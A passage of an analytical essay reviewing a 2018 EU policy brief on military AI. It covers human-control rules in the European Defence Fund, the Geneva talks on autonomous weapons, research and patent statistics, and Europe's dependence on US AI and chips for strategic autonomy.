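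Turek nevertheless considers this the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. All 27 member states voted for it, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. Because they accepted the term as a legal test for spending, they would find it awkward to argue elsewhere that it is too vague for law. Turek suggests inviting EDF officials to those talks to explain how they apply the term.

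The ethics review depends heavily on the applicants, because companies first assess their own proposals. The Commission then screens the proposals with independent experts, examines the serious cases more closely and must reject any that are ethically unacceptable. Applicants have to list the functions that a weapon will perform autonomously. If their AI supports human decisions, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process, which is an appropriate requirement for AI that ranks casualties. But the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT, 2025) calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and complains that outsiders cannot see how the checks work. This criticism is hard to disprove because the decisions are not published.

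The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). One reason given in its preamble is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. A military system that is also used for humanitarian work or law enforcement falls under the Act. Facial recognition on a civilian border mission, one of the brief's examples, is therefore not exempt merely because the mission belongs to the EU's security and defence policy. It is less clear how far the Act applies to missions outside EU territory.

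### The talks in Geneva

International law still does not provide the missing rule. Fiott and Lindstrom mentioned the discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and expected a future EU strategy to favour multilateral responses. Eight years later those discussions were still going on. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. On 18 November that year, during a review conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

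The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Seven countries, including the EU members Austria, Belgium and Ireland, had proposed proper negotiations. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

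Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how negotiators weakened the text. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol, but by two in the morning on the last night, the draft spoke only of negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Løvold, who blames the United States as well as Russia, writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

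The change of verb may matter less than it seems, because the UN committee that drafted the 2024 convention on cybercrime also had a mandate to "elaborate" one. The bigger losses are the reference to prohibitions and any promise that the result will bind states. Supporters could take the treaty to another forum where no single state has a veto, but Russia and the United States could then refuse to join.

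### The case against arming with AI at all

The views described so far concern the conditions under which the EU should use military AI. Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament for the German party Die Linke, rejects the assumption that the EU should use it at all. In her introduction to a study by Christoph Marischka, which she published in 2020, she argues that arming the EU with AI itself threatens Europe's people. She says it takes money from health and care, creates new means of surveillance and propaganda, and makes conflict between major powers more likely. She expects a "creeping loss of control" rather than a sudden takeover by machines, and wants the EU to focus on regulating autonomous weapons and cyber warfare.

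In *Artificial Intelligence in European Defence*, Marischka explains how people could lose control over the use of force even while governments promise that a person will confirm each use. Linking sensors directly to weapons shortens the time for a decision. Armies respond by having people approve an area and a period within which the system finds and attacks targets itself. Missile defences on many European warships already work this way, and Marischka expects that a mass attack by autonomous systems would leave no time for human decisions. The EDF's exception for defensive countermeasures concerns this kind of defence.

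Marischka also doubts that AI will bring the military superiority its supporters expect, and sees the enthusiasm for it largely as a way for companies to obtain public funds. These doubts are compatible with calling AI dangerous, because a weapon that performs worse than expected can still lead to war.

Fiott and Lindstrom do not address this objection directly, but they point out that the United States, China and to some extent Russia are "taking strides" in AI-enabled weapons and surveillance. They imply that European restraint would leave Europe weaker without making anyone safer, because its rivals are arming anyway.

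Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made that answer much stronger than it was in 2018 or 2020. The failure in Geneva also weakens Demirel's alternative, because Russia can block the regulation that is supposed to replace armament. But every government in an arms race can give the same answer, and doing so keeps the race going. The answer also covers less of the brief than it may seem to. Russian drones are a reason to build defences against drones, and perhaps to build similar drones, but not to scan faces at a border post in a country the EU is trying to help or to let software rank evacuation plans by expected deaths.

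## From European AI research to defence capability and strategic autonomy

Fiott and Lindstrom end their brief by suggesting that AI could enhance the EU's strategic autonomy, meaning its ability to act in security and defence without depending on others for decisions, forces or technology. They don't set out the reasoning in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU is among the world leaders in academic research on AI.
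2. It turns too little of that research into products, civil or military.
3. Most progress in AI will come from civilian companies and laboratories.
4. The EU should therefore fund more applied research and build relationships with civilian firms and institutes.
5. If it does this well, AI will improve its missions and equipment, and the EU will depend less on others.

The argument is weakest between steps 4 and 5. Fiott and Lindstrom name Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft as the companies making the advances, and all five are American. If the EU worked closely with the leading civilian firms, it could become both more capable and more dependent on them.

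### Counting articles and patents

The evidence for Europe's lead in AI research comes from a Scopus search for the keyword "Artificial Intelligence", which found about 62,000 journal articles published since 2008. Research centres in the EU's 28 member states published 19,051 of them (30.7 per cent), compared with 9,671 from China (15.6 per cent) and 9,572 from the United States (15.4 per cent).

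The EU total included 3,547 British articles, and the UK left the EU in January 2020. Without them the EU has 15,504, or about 25 per cent of the world total, which is still well ahead of China. This figure is approximate because removing every British article also removes those with a French co-author, for example, which should still count towards the EU total. And if the original EU figure is a sum of national counts, it was already too high because it counts such articles twice.

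The EU also had more people than the United States in 2018, about 510 million compared with 327 million, so a two-to-one EU lead in articles is about 1.3 to one per person.

Searching for a single keyword also misses many relevant papers. A paper on finding ships with a neural network may mention "deep learning" and "computer vision" but never "artificial intelligence". The brief's chart covers journal articles, while machine-learning researchers often publish at conferences. It would leave out the 2017 conference paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even if that paper were included, a raw count would give it the same weight as an article that nobody read. Fiott and Lindstrom acknowledge part of the problem, warning that research output is a poor guide to what is useful for defence.

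The most comparable current figures come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). China produced 17.8 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2024, according to iAfrica, a news site that reported on the survey. European publications accounted for 19.5 per cent of citations and American ones for 12.6 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* ranks China first in publications, citations and patents granted. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2018 search, because the survey defines AI differently and they do not cover a whole decade. Still, European research evidently remains influential, and the claim that the EU is "one of the world leaders" is now more accurate than the 30.7 per cent figure.

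The brief's evidence is thinner for the second step, the failure to turn research into products. Fiott and Lindstrom found just over 200 AI-related patents on the European Patent Register, many of them filed by manufacturers from outside the EU. They compare this with over 450 patents for cloud computing and over 10,000 for products related to cars. But carmakers have been patenting for more than a century, and European law does not allow patents on computer programs "as such". A company may also keep its software secret, or its patent application may describe an AI braking system simply as a brake. Fiott and Lindstrom sensibly write of "question marks" over how far Europe applies its research.

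Later evidence supports their suspicion much more strongly than their own evidence did. According to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*, China received 97,206 of the 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, or about 74 per cent, and the United States received 12.1 per cent. That left less than 14 per cent for everyone else, including Europe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* credits American organisations with 50 "notable" AI models in 2025, Chinese ones with 30 and South Korean ones with five.

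Lower private investment is part of the explanation. Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, cite private investment in AI companies of $52 billion in the United States, $17 billion in China and $6 billion in the EU. They also cite a study by the Commission's research centre, which found that the EU was relatively strong in research output but that its AI companies were less inclined to innovate. A European laboratory with an excellent idea may therefore have to look to American investors for the money to turn it into a product.

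### The brief's suggestions and what followed

The brief contains no formal recommendations. Its suggestions are scattered across several pages, mostly in the conclusion:

- Put more effort into applied research and innovation, in both the civil and defence sectors.
- Build relationships with civilian firms and research institutes.
- Use the European Defence Fund (EDF) to think through how defence could use AI and how much the EU should invest.
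- Build on the studies, workshops and meetings of the European Defence Agency (EDA).
- Reflect on AI jointly with NATO.
- Favour multilateral responses to military AI.

The main test of the last suggestion is the Geneva talks, where governments have still not agreed to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The EDF provides the most evidence on the other suggestions.

When Fiott and Lindstrom wrote, the Commission planned to set aside 5 per cent of the Fund for disruptive technologies, a category that includes AI. A year later ECFR gave the figure as "up to 8 percent", and the 2021 regulation set a range of 4 to 8 per cent. According to Fiott's (2026) review of the Fund's first five years, disruptive technologies received €46 million of about €1.07 billion in the 2025 round of projects. That is 4.3 per cent, a little below the original plan and close to the legal minimum, although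 the legal range applies to the whole budget, not to each year.

In an earlier review, Fiott (2025) gives a higher figure of 9.3 per cent for disruptive technologies, but this is their share of the 225 projects from the first four rounds, not of the funding. The two shares can differ greatly. Naval combat accounted for only 3.1 per cent of projects, about seven, but received €433 million, more than a tenth of the total funding.

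None of these figures shows what the EU spends on AI for defence. Adding cyber, "information superiority" and digital transformation to disruptive technologies gives €166 million for 2025, or about 16 per cent of the round. Some of that probably went to things other than AI, and the total excludes any AI in tank or satellite projects. Fiott and Lindstrom wanted the Fund to help the EU decide how much to invest in AI, which would be easier if the Commission published how much it already invests.

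ALTISS, a swarm of drones for protecting troops, is one Fund-supported project that clearly involves AI. According to Inside Telecom, its AI plans missions, locates things of intelligence value and divides tasks among the drones, so that one operator can oversee the whole swarm. The design rules out any decision to kill without human authorisation. The brief suggests a very similar use for swarms, showing EU forces what is happening around them.

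AI is less visible in PESCO, the framework for joint projects. Calderaro and Blumfelde examined 60 of its projects and found only one that named AI directly: MUSAS, a system of unmanned vessels for hunting submarines. Another nine involved unmanned systems without mentioning AI. The count probably understates the use of AI, since an unmanned vehicle may well need AI that its project summary does not mention, but it does not suggest that AI is a priority.

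The Fund has done more to connect companies with researchers. It spent €5.2 billion on 282 projects between 2021 and 2025. Fraunhofer, the German network of applied research institutes, took part in 60 of them and the Dutch institute TNO in 50, and 104 universities had been involved by 2025. The brief called for this kind of link between research and application. However, the most frequent participants are established defence companies, with Thales in 105 projects and Leonardo in 75, so the Fund may not be the best way to reach civilian firms, as Fiott and Lindstrom wanted the EU to do.

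Civilian firms may also refuse defence work. The brief mentions Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, as an example of American progress. Google worked on it, but after staff protests the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Fiott and Lindstrom leave this out, although it bears directly on their advice to build relationships with civilian firms.

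It is too early to tell whether the EDF projects have produced anything that armed forces use. Fiott notes that public data doesn't show how successful each project has been, and he hopes the Commission will publish results. In the same review he warns against assuming that projects must deliver weapons or components, because the Fund also supports ideas and ways of cooperating. His warning is reasonable for basic research, but the complaint in 2018 was that Europe had plenty of ideas and too few applications, and a fund that counts cooperation as a success could repeat that problem.

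Fiott is surely right that some projects ought to fail. He blames "risk aversion" and a "bean-counting" mentality for holding back European innovation. If every project backed by a fund for disruptive technology succeeded, the fund would probably be choosing projects that were not very disruptive. This makes publication more important, because outsiders cannot distinguish useful failures from wasted money unless they can see them.

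### Working with NATO

On 14 November 2019, about a year after the brief, the institute followed up its suggestion about NATO with a conference in Brussels, held with Finland, which then chaired the Council of the EU. According to EUISS's *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, participants thought that the EU could lead on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and NATO on military standards. They discussed a joint centre of excellence for AI, a common vocabulary and a framework for data sharing, which could start with how the EU and NATO each label their data.

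Labelling matters because software learns from labels. If one navy marks a small armed boat as "hostile" and another marks it as "fishing vessel, armed", a system trained on both sets of images will learn to classify such boats inconsistently.

Participants also saw obstacles. The EU and NATO sometimes disagreed about autonomous weapons and about how far governments should direct industry. Some member states had no published position on AI, and the American military AI strategy did not mention NATO. Several participants doubted that European ethics rules would have much effect while other countries developed the technology.

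The American position is now a bigger obstacle than it was in 2019. In *Europeanising NATO*, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) describes how the allies had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI under American leadership. European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with these principles. The second Trump administration has since put speed first and rejected regulatory constraints. European governments still have reason to reflect jointly with NATO, but they can no longer assume it will lead to shared rules.

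### Would AI make the EU more autonomous?

The EU would need to know what it wants military AI for, and in 2019 its two largest members, Germany and France, disagreed. In her ECFR paper on Europe's limited thinking about military AI, Ulrike Franke described France as treating AI as a matter of geopolitical competition. The French defence ministry planned to invest €100 million a year in AI research and in September 2019 published a military AI strategy, the first in Europe. Germany's national AI strategy had one sentence on security and defence, which left responsibility to the defence ministry. Franke feared that the split would hamper joint projects such as a planned fighter jet. She wanted the Commission to draft a coordinating strategy for military AI, with clear red lines and shared systems for training algorithms.

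More than five years later, Clingendael complained that the EU still lacked a short-term strategy for military AI. The urgency comes from a December 2024 warning by the director of Dutch military intelligence that Russia could be ready for a conflict with NATO before 2030. Clingendael suggested that the EDA could help coordinate a faster approach. This would build on the agency's work, as Fiott and Lindstrom proposed, and add a deadline, which their proposal lacked.

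Calderaro and Blumfelde doubt that the EU could achieve autonomy in AI even with a better plan. They divide AI into data, algorithms and computing hardware, and argue that a country has sovereignty over AI only if it has sovereignty over all three. The EU's data protection law binds foreign companies that serve people in Europe, which gives the EU influence over how they handle data. But regulation does not create a European chip industry or a leading AI company. The EU also lacks the kind of coherent defence strategy that the United States and China use to drive AI development. Calderaro and Blumfelde conclude that the EU has few means of becoming a global leader in AI beyond its power to regulate.

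Events in 2026 supported their emphasis on dependence. In June the United States restricted foreign access to advanced AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time. Scaling Up Europe’s Defence AI Industry* (2026). The brief divides AI into three layers, with chips, data centres and energy at the bottom, general models in the middle and applications on top. New European defence firms mostly build applications. A decision in Washington can disable an application that uses an American model to analyse battlefield reports, even if a European company wrote the software and a European army owns it. ICDS therefore argues that strategic autonomy requires control over all three layers, or at least uninterrupted access to them.

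"Uninterrupted access" is a more realistic standard than control, because nobody fully controls the supply of AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States depends on a foreign supplier. That dependence is a serious risk, but the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Europe depends on Taiwan for chips and also relies on the United States for much of its other AI infrastructure.

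Autonomy does not require global leadership, which is a good reply to the pessimists. Software that finds ships in satellite images can run on computers the EU owns and does not need the world's best language model. An army that keeps a copy of a model on its own machines can still use it after the supplier withdraws, though without updates. For each system, the EU could ask what would stop working, and how soon, if a foreign government cut off supply. By that test, AI could already make some EU missions more autonomous.

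The reply is less convincing for the most demanding uses. In its brief on NATO, ICDS argues that European allies need advanced models to coordinate operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and must be able to do so without the United States. It wants them to build an entire European AI industry for this purpose. Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, instead seeks technological sovereignty in cooperation with the United States. This is cheaper and keeps Europe close to the best technology, but after June 2026 it requires considerable trust in American export policy.

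AI makes the EU more autonomous only where Europeans can keep the system running by themselves, a condition the brief does not state. Otherwise, AI may make a mission faster and better informed while giving another government a new way to stop the mission.

### Fiott's later work

Fiott has continued to write about both parts of the argument. In *Controlled adaptation and integration* (2026), he examines defence AI in Belgium for the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. The title's emphasis on integration fits the 2018 idea of AI as something armed forces add to what they already have.

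The 2018 brief mentioned strategic autonomy twice, in its introduction and closing sentence, as a possible benefit of AI. In an October 2026 article on European defence, however, Fiott treats dependence on the United States as the central problem. Europeans rely on the US for the capabilities that make modern joint operations possible, the industrial capacity to sustain a long war and much of NATO's command structure. Fiott adds an "intellectual dependency", a habit of leaving strategic thought to Washington that has made Europeans lazy and cautious.

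Fiott thinks money alone will not solve this, since European allies already spend well over €400 billion a year on defence. The EDF, at about €1 billion a year, amounts to roughly a quarter of one per cent of that spending, and in his review of the Fund he calls for "substantially greater investment".

Fix and Fiott (2026), in *Europe's Defense Dilemma*, compare three ways of organising European defence as the United States withdraws: a more European NATO, a defence union inside the EU, and a coalition of willing states that includes Ukraine. They expect some combination of the three. An EU defence union would be the better option if the Americans left mostly or entirely. A coalition would be more flexible in a crisis but lack central planning. The 2018 brief was written on the assumption that the EU would keep running missions abroad alongside a US-led NATO.

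This is consistent with the brief's claim that AI could help, but it makes that help look smaller. Fix and Fiott report that in October 2026 the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warning of ballistic missiles. AI can help officers interpret such warnings faster, but only if they have satellites and radars to detect the launch.
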